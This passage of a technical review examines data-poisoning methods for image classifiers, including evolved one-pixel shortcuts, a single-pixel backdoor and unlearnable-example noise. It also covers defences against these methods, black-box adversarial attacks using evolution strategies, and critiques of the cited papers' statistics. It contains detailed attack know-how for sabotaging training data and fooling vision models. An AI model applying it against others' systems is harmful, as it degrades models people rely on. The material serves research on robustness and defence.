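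Chaudhury and Yamasaki looked for the same effect with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the image regions that support a given class. They averaged the maps of 100 MNIST test images per class for a network trained on images with one evolved pixel. The highlighted regions had shifted from the digits to the background. This fits the shortcut explanation, although a pixel placed there by hand might well have the same effect.

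### Evolved pixels against random ones

The search used small networks, with two convolutional layers for greyscale images and six for colour. Chaudhury and Yamasaki then trained larger networks on the perturbed images, which tested the patterns on networks not used in the search. The table gives clean accuracy in percent on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten digit classes. Each network trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Each figure is an average of three runs.

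| Training images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 1.0 | 92.3 ± 1.2 |
| One random pixel | 30.3 ± 8.6 | 41.4 ± 8.9 | 36.3 ± 4.2 |
| One pixel at the left edge | 91.8 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 1.8 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |
| One evolved pixel | 31.3 ± 6.3 | 37.2 ± 10.4 | 32.1 ± 9.4 |
| Two evolved pixels | 14.9 ± 2.4 | 18.4 ± 3.8 | 18.8 ± 4.7 |
| Five evolved pixels | 9.3 ± 0.9 | 11.0 ± 0.3 | 16.1 ± 8.4 |

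One evolved pixel per training image lowers ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images from 93.5% to 31.3%, and five lower it to 9.3%, about the same as guessing at random among the ten digits.

It is much less clear whether evolution contributed to the damage. The random baseline draws pixel positions from the same uniform distribution that the search starts from. On ResNet-20, the random pixel did slightly more damage than the evolved one. On the other two networks the evolved pixel was ahead by 4.2 points, but if the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of each difference is between 6 and 8 points. Averaged over the three networks, the evolved pixel's advantage is 2.5 points with a standard error of about 4. Chaudhury and Yamasaki write that their method consistently outperforms the baseline, but these figures do not support that for one-pixel changes.

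The table has no random baseline for two and five pixels. Accuracy falls steeply as pixels are added, but random pixels might have the same effect, since each added pixel gives the network another clue to the label. A good control would draw as many random patterns as the search tried, score them in the same way and keep the best.

The comparison with Jacobsen and colleagues' method, which uses a pixel on the left edge, is also misleading. Chaudhury and Yamasaki attribute their advantage over it to optimisation, but random pixels beat it by 50 to 62 points without any optimisation. They attribute that gap to data augmentation. Augmentation that shifts or crops images can easily remove a pixel at the edge.

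The rising error curves on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are better evidence that the search helped, because they start from random positions. They show progress on the small networks used for scoring. On SVHN, any such progress with one pixel was too small to detect on the larger networks.

### Whether the optimiser matters

Chaudhury and Yamasaki also varied the rule that updates the network's weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp also divide each step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Over five runs on each dataset, networks trained on the evolved pixels with Adam or RMSProp had very low accuracy on clean images, while those trained with SGD did consistently better. Adabound, which combines the two approaches, gave accuracy in between.

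The paper attributes this to adaptive methods adjusting to the geometry of the data and therefore overfitting to the added pixels, while SGD's strategy does not depend on the data. But SGD computes its gradients from the same perturbed images. It differs from adaptive methods in how it scales the steps, and the paper has no experiment that connects this scaling to the network's use of the added pixels.

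They also compared the two solutions by moving the weights gradually from those found by SGD to those found by Adam and measuring the loss along the way. The loss rose more sharply around the SGD solution, even though it worked better on clean images. This counts against the popular idea that flat minima generalise better, but it does not explain why SGD avoided the shortcut. The paper calls for more analysis of this.

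Later results show that SGD gives no general protection. Wu and colleagues trained their convolutional networks using SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, and changing a single pixel still reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 15.56%. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) goes further and reports that networks trained with SGD favour simple features, while Adam leads to richer features and makes networks more robust to misleading ones. For a two-layer network on synthetic data, it proves that gradient descent learns a linear rule while Adam learns a nonlinear one closer to the best possible.

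Pixel brightness may explain some of the disagreement. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes training on digits with an added pixel under SGD, Adam and the newer optimiser Muon. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, but more intense pixels hurt it more than the other two. This is consistent with SGD's failure in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, who set each colour channel of the pixel to its minimum or maximum. The evolved pixels may have been less extreme, and momentum could also play a part. Varying brightness, momentum and optimiser separately on the evolved patterns would help settle the question.

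### Choosing pixels without training networks

If a pixel works because it reveals the label, it may be possible to find a good one without training a network for every candidate. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) picked one position at random instead of searching, and set its blue channel to zero in all training images of a single class. Their main aim was to create a backdoor, so that the same pixel would later make the network assign images of another class to the tampered class. Adding the pixel to test images of a second class raised VGG-16's error rate on that class from 5.3% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.7% to 98.9% on SVHN. DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, was somewhat more resistant, with error rates of 60.7% and 68.1%.

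These errors occur on test images that contain the pixel, so they do not lower clean accuracy. Alberti and colleagues also wanted the network to stop recognising clean images of the tampered class, which would lower clean accuracy, but only for that class. Their preliminary trials on ImageNet suggest that larger images need more than one altered pixel.

Wu and colleagues did search for the best pixel, but used only statistics of the images. For each class, they tried all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image with eight extreme colours, which makes 8,192 combinations. They scored each combination by

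average change across the class / variance of that change.

A high score means that the new colour differs strongly from the original in nearly every image of the class, which makes the pixel a dependable cue. Finding the pixels for all of CIFAR-10 takes about 30 seconds, less time than training most networks.

The One-Pixel Shortcut reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56% and DenseNet-121's from 94.10% to 11.45%. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.18% to 9.68%. Larger networks also failed on CIFAR-10, where versions of one architecture with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights all ended with accuracies between about 15% and 22%.

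Unlike the SVHN table, these experiments show a clear benefit from choosing the pixel well. Ten runs with a random position and colour for each class gave an average clean accuracy of 50.67%, with a standard deviation of 11.29. The chosen pixels gave 15.56%, just over three standard deviations lower. Random pixels lowered accuracy a lot in both studies, but in this one they left much more room for chosen pixels to lower it further.

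The pixel's position mattered more than its colour. When Wu and colleagues fixed the position for each class but randomised the colour, clean accuracy was 46.22%. With a fixed colour in varying positions, it was 85.34%, not far below normal. Choosing the pixels from only 1% of the images and applying them to the whole training set still reduced accuracy to 32.87%.

Exhaustive search over one pixel takes so little compute that CMA-ES is unnecessary. The number of combinations grows quickly with more pixels, so an evolutionary search could have an advantage there, especially since it can account for how the pixels work together. But Wu and colleagues lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.74%, about chance level, with three pixels, so a more elaborate search could gain almost nothing under standard training. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on preventing or removing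 what models learn, lists eight major shortcut methods that need no gradients, none of which uses an evolution strategy.

### Perturbations made with gradients

Most research on unlearnable data does use gradients, and spreads small changes over the whole image, usually within 8/255 per value. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two main objectives. Error-minimising noise solves

min over δ, min over θ, of Σ L(θ; x + δ, y),

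where θ stands for the network's weights and L for its loss. The program alternates between the two minimisations: it trains a stand-in network for a while, then adjusts the noise so that the loss falls further. Both steps pull in the same direction, which avoids the difficulty of differentiating through a full training run. The noise becomes a label cue much like the pixel, only fainter and more spread out.

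Error-maximising noise replaces the first "min" with "max". In practice, a program can train a network on clean images and then run an ordinary test-time attack on every training image. The most effective version is a targeted attack, which gives each image features that the network associates with another class but keeps the correct label. A new network trained on these images therefore learns to connect those features with the wrong labels.

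In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. Class-wise error-minimising noise left ResNet-18 with 19.19% clean accuracy after 100 epochs, and targeted error-maximising noise made with 250 steps of PGD left it with 8.15%. One attack changed the label that a trained ResNet-18 gave to every training image, yet a network trained on those images still reached 80% clean accuracy.

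They also tested random patterns without optimisation. One consisted of four flat-coloured patches in each image, with colours drawn at random for each class and changes of at most 8/255. It reduced final accuracy to 11.45%, lower than the error-minimising noise did. As with random pixels on SVHN, an arbitrary pattern that identifies the class can cause most of the drop in accuracy.

Final accuracy can exaggerate the damage. The network trained on the 250-step PGD images reached 57.30% in epoch 8 before falling to 8.15%, so someone with a few clean images to check progress could stop there and keep the better network. With the four random patches, accuracy peaked at 24.51%, the lowest peak among the 25. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that patterns which networks learn quickly tend to keep this peak low, because the network learns little that is useful before it starts relying on the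 shortcut. The SVHN table gives accuracy after 30 epochs but no peaks, so it does not show how much stopping early would help against evolved pixels.

### Countermeasures

A trainer who suspects tampering can alter the images again during training. Wu and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the following accuracies on clean images (in percent).

| Training method | Clean images | One-Pixel Shortcut | Error-minimising noise | Both combined |
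|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 |

Cutout covers a random part of each image and RandAugment applies random transformations, so both can hide or move the shortcut pixel. But when Wu and colleagues altered four pixels instead of one, RandAugment restored accuracy to only 33.51%. Adversarial training perturbs each training image with PGD, here by up to 8/255 per value, and teaches the network to label it correctly. This makes the network insensitive to noise of that size, but the shortcut pixel can change by the full range from 0 to 1.

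Evolved pixels probably have similar weaknesses, since they are also small, local and fixed for each class. Alberti and colleagues suggest median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated dots. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) describes a method that relies on the shortcut being simple. It first trains a linear classifier on the perturbed images. For class-wise patterns, the classifier's weights come to resemble the patterns, so the method then removes each image's component along those weights. On One-Pixel Shortcut data, this recovered more accuracy than subtracting the average image of each class.

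Work from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on noise spread over the whole image, which remains very effective without countermeasures. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), error-minimising noise reduced clean accuracy from 94.11% to 26.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.13% to 1.20% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Such noise is also getting easier to make. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes a method that needs only linear classifiers as stand-ins for the target network.

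Adversarial training can undo most of the noise's effect even when its budget is smaller than the noise. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), networks trained on images with error-minimising noise reached a clean accuracy of 24.17% under standard training, 52.81% under adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, and 84.29% with a budget of 4/255. The same 4/255 training on clean images reaches 89.77%. Newer perturbations are more resistant. Those in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) held an adversarially trained network to 74.5%, 21.5 points below training on the original images. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) reports a perturbation that kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at or below 54.78% under every defence tried, including one that cleans the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

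In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) first train a network on the perturbed images until it depends on the shortcut. They then use gradients to find combinations of up to 18 kinds of transformation that raise this network's loss, assuming that these destroy the shortcut. Training with the learned transformations restored ResNet-18 to 80.0% clean accuracy on error-minimising CIFAR-10. Randomly chosen transformations reached 77.29% and did better than the learned ones on two of the other perturbations tested.

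Pretrained networks pose a more basic problem for making data unlearnable. Many developers start from a network that has already learned general visual features, and such a network no longer finds the shortcut so much easier to learn than the real object. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured 16.42% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on images with error-minimising noise, but 61.82% for one pretrained on ImageNet. With another type of noise, designed to transfer between training methods, pretraining raised accuracy from 10.67% to 82.72%, almost the 84.10% that the pretrained network reached after training on clean data.

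Li and colleagues also propose their own countermeasure, BAIT. It optimises the pattern for each class so that adding it to an image of a different class makes the network predict the pattern's class. The pattern therefore has to influence the prediction more than the visible object does. With BAIT, the pretrained network reached only 14.40% accuracy. Heavy JPEG compression raised this to 68.08% but obviously damaged the images.

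It is unclear how a one-pixel change would perform in these tests, because Li and colleagues did not include pixel shortcuts in their comparison. Wu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 pretrained on clean CIFAR-10 still learned the One-Pixel Shortcut when they continued training it on the altered images. Zhang and colleagues warn that low accuracy straight after training can be misleading, because small changes to the finished network's weights may recover knowledge that the perturbation seemed to have blocked.

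## Turning an attack on an image into a search problem

An evolution strategy can try thousands of candidate perturbations on a single image when attacking a trained network. Before the first query, the attacker decides how to score a candidate, how to enforce the limit on perturbation size, and which numbers to vary. The attack's chance of success depends heavily on these choices.

### Cross-entropy and margin

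In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) maximised the cross-entropy −ln p_y in untargeted attacks, where p_y is the network's score for the correct class y. In targeted attacks they maximised ln p_t, where p_t is the score for the target class t. The main alternative is the margin, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one or, for a targeted attack, p_t minus the highest other score. The margin is above zero exactly when the attack succeeds, whereas cross-entropy has no fixed threshold for success.

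The table gives both fitness values for a photograph of a cat and three perturbed versions of it, with "truck" as the label for the targeted attack. Higher values are better for both.

| Image | Cat, dog, truck | Untargeted cross-entropy | Untargeted margin | Targeted cross-entropy | Targeted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.51 | −0.30 | −2.30 | −0.50 |
| A | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.73 | −0.02 | −2.81 | −0.42 |
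| B | 0.44, 0.30, 0.26 | 0.82 | −0.14 | −1.35 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.47, 0.51, 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.04 | −3.91 | −0.49 |

In the untargeted attack, cross-entropy ranks B first because B has the lowest cat score, although the network still labels B a cat and already labels C a dog. The margin ranks C first and A second. A program that stops at the first success, as Qiu and colleagues' does, would stop at C with either fitness function. The choice of function matters earlier in the search, when the batch contains only images like A and B and the two functions move the mean in different directions. With only two classes, the functions would always give the same ranking, so CMA-ES would behave identically with either.

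In the targeted attack, B is the better image under both functions, but A improves on the original only under the margin, because its cat score fell further than its truck score. Roith and colleagues use the margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) ran the same untargeted attacks with both functions on Inception-v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They considered the results similar, but using the margin reduced the average number of queries from 630 to 491 for CMA-ES and from 510 to 347 for a version of the (1+1)-ES. The medians hardly changed, so the reduction came mostly from the harder images.

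### Three ways to enforce an L-infinity budget

A Gaussian can produce values of any size, so the attack needs a way to keep each change within ±ε. The simplest is clipping, which leaves the search unconstrained and cuts off any excess just before the program queries the network. With an ε of 0.05, proposed changes of 0.06 and 0.60 then produce the same image and the same fitness. These flat regions give the search no signal to return once it is far outside the budget, and Roith and colleagues found that they slightly worsen the results.

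Projection also cuts off whatever exceeds the permitted range, but it does this by moving the search's current point back into the range after every step, as PGD does. Roith and colleagues use it for NES and consensus-based optimization. It suits CMA-ES less well because the evolution paths would record moves that the projection had partly undone.

The third method changes the variables. The search varies an unrestricted number w for each value, and the actual change is

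δ = ε tanh(w).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so δ always stays within the budget. At w = 1 the change is 76% of ε, at w = 2 it is 96%, and at w = 3 it is 99.5%. CMA-ES can search over w without modification.

Roith and colleagues compared clipping and tanh using diagonal CMA-ES. They ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, varying all 3,072 values of each image. With clipping, 0.5% of attacks failed and the successful ones took 984 queries on average, while with tanh none failed and the average was 840. They noticed only minor differences between tanh and projection.

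### Corners of the box and the step size

The permitted perturbations form a box with one dimension per pixel value. The best perturbations tend to lie at the corners of this box, where every value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. Moon, An and Song (2019) explain why in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. In the linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues used, each value contributes its change times the slope of the fitness with respect to that value, so it contributes most at +ε or −ε, depending on the slope's sign.

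Real networks are not linear, so Moon and colleagues also ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 against an adversarially trained network. Most values in the resulting perturbations were at one of the two limits. On 100 images, a local search restricted to corners reached slightly higher loss than PGD. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, this restriction reduces the number of possible perturbations from a 3,780-digit number to a 925-digit one. That is still far too many to try, but the search now needs to find only the sign of each change.

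The attack can work even when many of those signs are wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave a random 20% of the values the correct sign and chose the other signs by coin toss, so about 60% were correct. A single step of 0.05 with these signs fooled the network on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

Under the tanh formula, δ reaches ±ε only when w is infinite. The search therefore has to keep moving outwards, whereas in most optimisation problems the step size should shrink as the search nears the solution. For this reason, Meunier and colleagues favour methods that can lengthen their steps quickly. Their searches start at w = 0 with σ = 1, where only about a third of the values in δ exceed 76% of ε in magnitude. If σ were 10, 84% of them would exceed 96% of ε, and every candidate would be close to a corner.

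CMA-ES lengthens its steps when successive moves agree in direction. The experiments in *Prior Convictions* suggest that successive moves should often agree, since successive gradients along an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The (1+1)-ES has no evolution path, but it can take occasional long steps if it draws from a Cauchy distribution instead of a Gaussian. About 20% of standard Cauchy draws lie more than three units from the centre, compared with 0.3% of standard normal draws. Switching to Cauchy draws raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 92.8% to 97.3%.

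Meunier and colleagues also tried searching only the corners. Each value gets two numbers, a and b, and the program picks +ε with probability e^a/(e^a + e^b) and −ε otherwise. Diagonal CMA-ES then searches over a and b. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, this cut the median number of queries from 191 to 38, while the success rate fell slightly, from 98.7% to 97.4%. In targeted attacks, the success rate fell from 94.0% to 64.2%. This larger drop may be due to noise in the fitness, since the same a and b can produce a different pattern at every query and a targeted attack needs more precision. It doesn't necessarily mean that the best targeted perturbations lie away from the corners.

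### Tiling

A large photograph has far more values than an attack can explore one at a time with a few thousand queries. Tiling reduces the number of values to search by dividing the image into a grid of squares and applying the same change to every pixel in a square, with separate changes for red, green and blue.

| Image | What the search varies | Variables | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 × 299 | Every value | 268,203 | none |
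| 299 × 299 | 50 tiles per side | 7,500 | 36-fold |
| 299 × 299 | 30 tiles per side | 2,700 | 99-fold |
| 224 × 224 | Every value | 150,528 | none |
| 224 × 224 | 32 tiles per side | 3,072 | 49-fold |

With 50 tiles per side, each tile is about 6 by 6 pixels.

The idea of tiling comes from *Prior Convictions*, where Ilyas and colleagues observed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients as well as similar colours. Applying one shared change to a tile works as well as changing each pixel separately if the gradients all have the same sign, but most of the effect cancels if the signs are random. For 36 gradients of equal size and random sign, the shared change would achieve only about 13% of the effect of 36 separate changes. Tiling therefore gives up some of the strongest perturbations to make good ones easier to find.

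Moon and colleagues shrink the tiles during the attack. They start with large tiles, each set to +ε or −ε, and flip a tile's sign when that improves the fitness. They then split each tile into four and repeat the process. Most attacks succeed while the tiles are still large.

### One random tiled pattern

Meunier and colleagues found that tiled noise can fool convolutional networks without any search. They assigned each tile +ε or −ε with equal probability, added the pattern to the image and queried the network once. With an ε of 0.05, this succeeded on a substantial share of ImageNet images. Inception-v3 was fooled less often than ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two other standard convolutional networks. The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks and for every ε tested, from 0.01 to 0.1.

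The linear approximation offers an explanation. Suppose all n values have slopes of size g. Independent random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically about εg√n. Now let 36 pixels at a time share one change, and assume that their slopes agree in sign. This leaves n/36 independent contributions of size 36εg, with a typical total of

36εg × √(n/36) = 6εg√n.

The same amount of noise has six times the effect. Larger tiles would increase the effect further until they became so large that the slopes inside them no longer pointed the same way, which would explain why an intermediate size works best.

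Meunier and colleagues report the success rates for each tile count and ε only as curves, but query counts from complete attacks quantify the effect. Qiu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using CMA-ES with 32 tiles per side.

| ε | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.53% | 1,276 |
| 0.03 | 99.60% | 335 |
| 0.05 | 99.87% | 21 |
| 0.07 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.09 | 100% | 1 |

The CMA-ES used by Qiu and colleagues draws 25 candidates before its first update, so a median of 21 means that at least half the attacks succeeded in the first batch, with random patterns. At an ε of 0.09, the first pattern was enough for at least half the images. The starting values, drawn from a standard normal distribution, help explain this. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, clipping at 0.05 sets about 96% of such values to ±ε, so the first candidates are almost exactly random corners.

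Search accounts for much more of the success on Inception-v3. With 50 tiles per side, an ε of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, Meunier and colleagues' CMA-ES fooled the classifier on 99.2% of images, while random search fooled it on 38.2%. Half of random search's successes came within five queries, and the thousands of queries that followed added comparatively little. Random search is a somewhat weak baseline here because it drew Gaussian values and passed them through tanh, which leaves most of them well short of the corners.

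Low median query counts in untargeted attacks at an ε of 0.05 or more are thus poor evidence that an optimiser is good. They may reflect little more than the tile size and the starting distribution. Small budgets test the optimiser better, and so do targeted attacks, because a random pattern is very unlikely to produce one chosen label out of a thousand. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues' CMA-ES succeeded on 77.09% of images with a median of 4,876 queries, far more than its first batch used.

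### Waves and squares

The search can vary the strengths of wave patterns that span the whole image, rather than varying tiles. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of such waves. Roith and colleagues keep the 28 lowest frequencies in each direction and set the rest to zero. This leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 variables for a 224 by 224 image, and the perturbations vary smoothly, without the sharp edges of tiles.

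Each coefficient affects every pixel, so limiting the coefficients one by one does not enforce an L-infinity budget. Roith and colleagues instead use an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. The transform preserves this quantity, so the program can check it directly on the coefficients. Their limit of 3.0 amounts to about 2/255 per value if the change is spread evenly.

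An attack's success also depends on how the search moves through the space. Consensus-based optimization normally changes all coefficients at once, and in this space it fooled Inception-v3 on 19.6% of images. When Roith and colleagues made it change one coefficient at a time, it succeeded on 59.1%.

They also tested a much smaller space of 50 squares, each described by its position and side length. The search adjusts only 150 numbers, because the squares' colours are chosen at random and then stay fixed. On Inception-v3, NES failed on 29.6% of images in this space, compared with 1.6% in the tiled space. Consensus-based optimization failed on 20.9%, but on only 1.2% when it could add new random squares freely instead of adjusting the same 50. Reducing the number of variables helps only if the smaller space still contains good perturbations and small moves lead towards them.

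### Regions that follow the image

The tiles of a regular grid don't follow the outlines of objects, so one tile may cover part of a dog and part of the lawn behind it. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025; preprint September 2023) instead uses superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour.

A clustering program forms the superpixels by grouping pixels according to colour and position. The attack then works through them as follows:

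1. It sets every value to +ε and tries −ε for the whole image.
2. It divides the image into at most four superpixels, and treats the three colour channels of each as separate regions.
3. It flips the sign of one region at a time, in random order, and keeps the flip unless the margin falls.
4. After trying every region, it allows four times as many superpixels and starts again.

One pass with up to 4, 16, 64 and 256 superpixels takes at most 1,021 queries. The procedure is a greedy search that learns no sampling distribution, but CMA-ES could use the same superpixels as variables.

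Oe and colleagues tested 19 ImageNet networks, most of them with defences against attacks, using an ε of 4/255. After 1,000 queries, the share of misclassified images was on average 2.10 percentage points higher with Superpixel Attack than with the best of four earlier attacks on each network. On one ResNet-50 with adversarial training, for example, the share was 50.16% with Superpixel Attack and 46.96% with the best earlier attack. These shares include images that the networks misclassified without any attack.

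The comparison changes both the regions and the search procedure, so superpixels may not explain all of the improvement. A separate experiment on a ResNet-18 kept the procedure fixed and varied only the regions. Regions that were both compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates. This supports fitting the search space to the image, though the gain over plain squares is modest.

An evolution strategy can also choose which regions to perturb. *Sensitive region aware black box adversarial attacks* (2023) describes a method that first maps the areas where a network is likely to be sensitive, then selects among them with an adaptive evolution strategy. The method reached a success rate of 96.43% on ImageNet while changing less than 20% of the pixels.

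### Searching over cameras and lights

A search can also change the scene an image shows instead of adding a perturbation to its pixels. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) describes CMA-Search, which moves the camera or the lights in a computer-generated scene and renders a new image for each candidate. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for its rotation and one for the field of view. Eleven numbers describe each light's position, direction, size and colour.

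Madan and colleagues trained their networks on about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and light settings uniformly from fixed ranges. CMA-Search starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and searches the same ranges for settings that make the network fail. The fitness it minimises is the probability of the correct class. It stops at the first misclassified image or after 15 generations.

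A covariance matrix for ten variables has only 55 separate entries, so CMA-ES can learn useful correlations quickly. At Hansen's default settings, 15 generations of ten candidates would replace about 42% of the matrix, far more than in a search over every pixel.

The next table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, the share of correctly classified images for which the search found a failure, and the average change in the settings as a percentage of their range. The shares are averages over ten rounds of 20 images. ViT and DeiT are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the other networks are convolutional.

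| Network | Accuracy (%) | Camera failures (%) | Camera change (%) | Light failures (%) | Light change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 | 6.52 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 1.79 | 36 | 5.36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 | 7.03 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 | 6.72 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 | 4.63 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 1.27 | 51 | 4.54 |
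| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 | 55 | 4.49 |

A camera movement of less than 2% of the range made ResNet-18 misclassify 71% of the images it had classified correctly. Such a movement can change many pixels by more than any usual ε, particularly along edges, so percentages of the range are not comparable with an L-infinity budget.

ResNet-18 already misclassified a quarter of ordinary test images, and camera failures become more frequent almost exactly in step with falling accuracy. If mistakes are scattered throughout the range of views, almost any search near a correct image will soon find one. Madan and colleagues report that they had difficulty finding failures with gradient descent through the renderer, but they give no figures for random camera movements. It is therefore unclear how much CMA-ES contributed, as it is with random tiles.

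A simpler experiment avoids the problem of low accuracy. Madan and colleagues trained small networks to separate two groups of random points whose coordinates never overlap. They attacked only networks with more than 99% accuracy, except for a few trained on very little data. With too few training points, CMA-Search found a failure near almost every correctly classified point. With 20 dimensions and 100,000 training points, it found failures less often for some networks. One of these had a failure rate of 14%, but retraining it on the same data from different starting weights raised the average failure rate to 99%.

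The failures lay close to the boundary of the correct class. This supports Madan and colleagues' view that networks misplace boundaries because training data rarely fall near them. They extend the explanation to images of objects, but the evidence there is weaker because nobody can draw the true boundary between pictures of cars and pictures of boats. They also used a second network to generate slightly shifted views of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-18 and OpenAI's CLIP model misclassified some of these views, but generated views may not belong to the distribution of the original photographs.

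## How well evolution strategies attack whole images

At an ε of 0.05, an evolution strategy that searches over tiles can change the label an undefended ImageNet network gives to nearly any photograph, usually within a few hundred queries. The choice of algorithm matters more when ε is smaller or when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In all the comparisons of evolution strategies here, the attacker sees both the network's scores and its label.

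### Three strategies on the same networks

Qiu and colleagues compared CMA-ES with NES and the (1+1)-ES, using 32 tiles per side and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 in percent. The targeted row presumably uses their default ε of 0.05.

| Attack | CMA-ES | NES | (1+1)-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 83.53 | 35.70 | 22.13 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.03 | 99.60 | 71.01 | 48.61 |
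| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 99.87 | 89.83 | 70.68 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.07 | 100 | 96.57 | 86.42 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.09 | 100 | 98.94 | 95.25 |
| Targeted | 77.09 | 4.24 | 6.22 |

The order was the same on the other two networks at an ε of 0.05. On Inception-v3, the hardest of the three to fool, CMA-ES succeeded on 98.91% of images, NES on 86.94% and the (1+1)-ES on 69.52%. The gaps narrow at large ε because random tiled patterns then fool the network with little optimisation. They are widest in the targeted attack, where CMA-ES succeeded more than ten times as often as either NES or the (1+1)-ES.

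### How failed runs distort query counts

An attack that fails uses up its whole query limit, so a few failures can dominate the average. The (1+1)-ES averaged 88.5 queries on the ResNet-50 images it solved at an ε of 0.05. Over all images its average was

0.7068 × 88.5 + 0.2932 × 10,000 = 62.6 + 2,932 ≈ 2,995 queries.

Failed attacks account for about 98% of this figure. If the query limit were 20,000 and the extra queries solved no more images, the average would rise to about 5,900, even though the search would do no worse on any image.

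Leaving out the failures biases the comparison against CMA-ES. CMA-ES averaged 281.2 queries on its successes, three times as many as the (1+1)-ES, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that the simpler method may suit an attacker with little computing power. But the CMA-ES average includes many hard images that the (1+1)-ES never solved. The medians, which here cover all runs, were 21 queries for CMA-ES and 17 for the (1+1)-ES, so both methods fooled the network about equally fast on the easier half of the images.

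A fairer method is to compare attacks only on images where all of them succeed. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) did this for attacks on Inception-v3 with an L2 budget. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success, compared with 651 for SimBA-DCT, but it failed on only 7.1% of images, while SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 647.

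Papers also differ in how they average query counts. Qiu and colleagues give the average over all runs and put the average over successes in brackets, while Roith and colleagues do the reverse. Meunier and colleagues average over successes only, so the average of 527 queries for their random search excludes the 62% of runs that failed after 10,000 queries.

### Algorithm or population size

In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, CMA-ES drew 25 candidates per generation for 400 generations, while NES and the (1+1)-ES drew one candidate per generation for 10,000 generations. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of population size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger population may explain the advantage of CMA-ES, and they call for further tests.

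Drawing one sample at a time hurts NES in particular, because the constant part of the fitness cancels out only over many samples. In the untargeted attacks, the fitness is the cross-entropy, which is never negative, so the mean moves even toward samples that make the image harder to misclassify. In the targeted attacks, the fitness is never positive, so the mean moves away from every sample, including the good ones.

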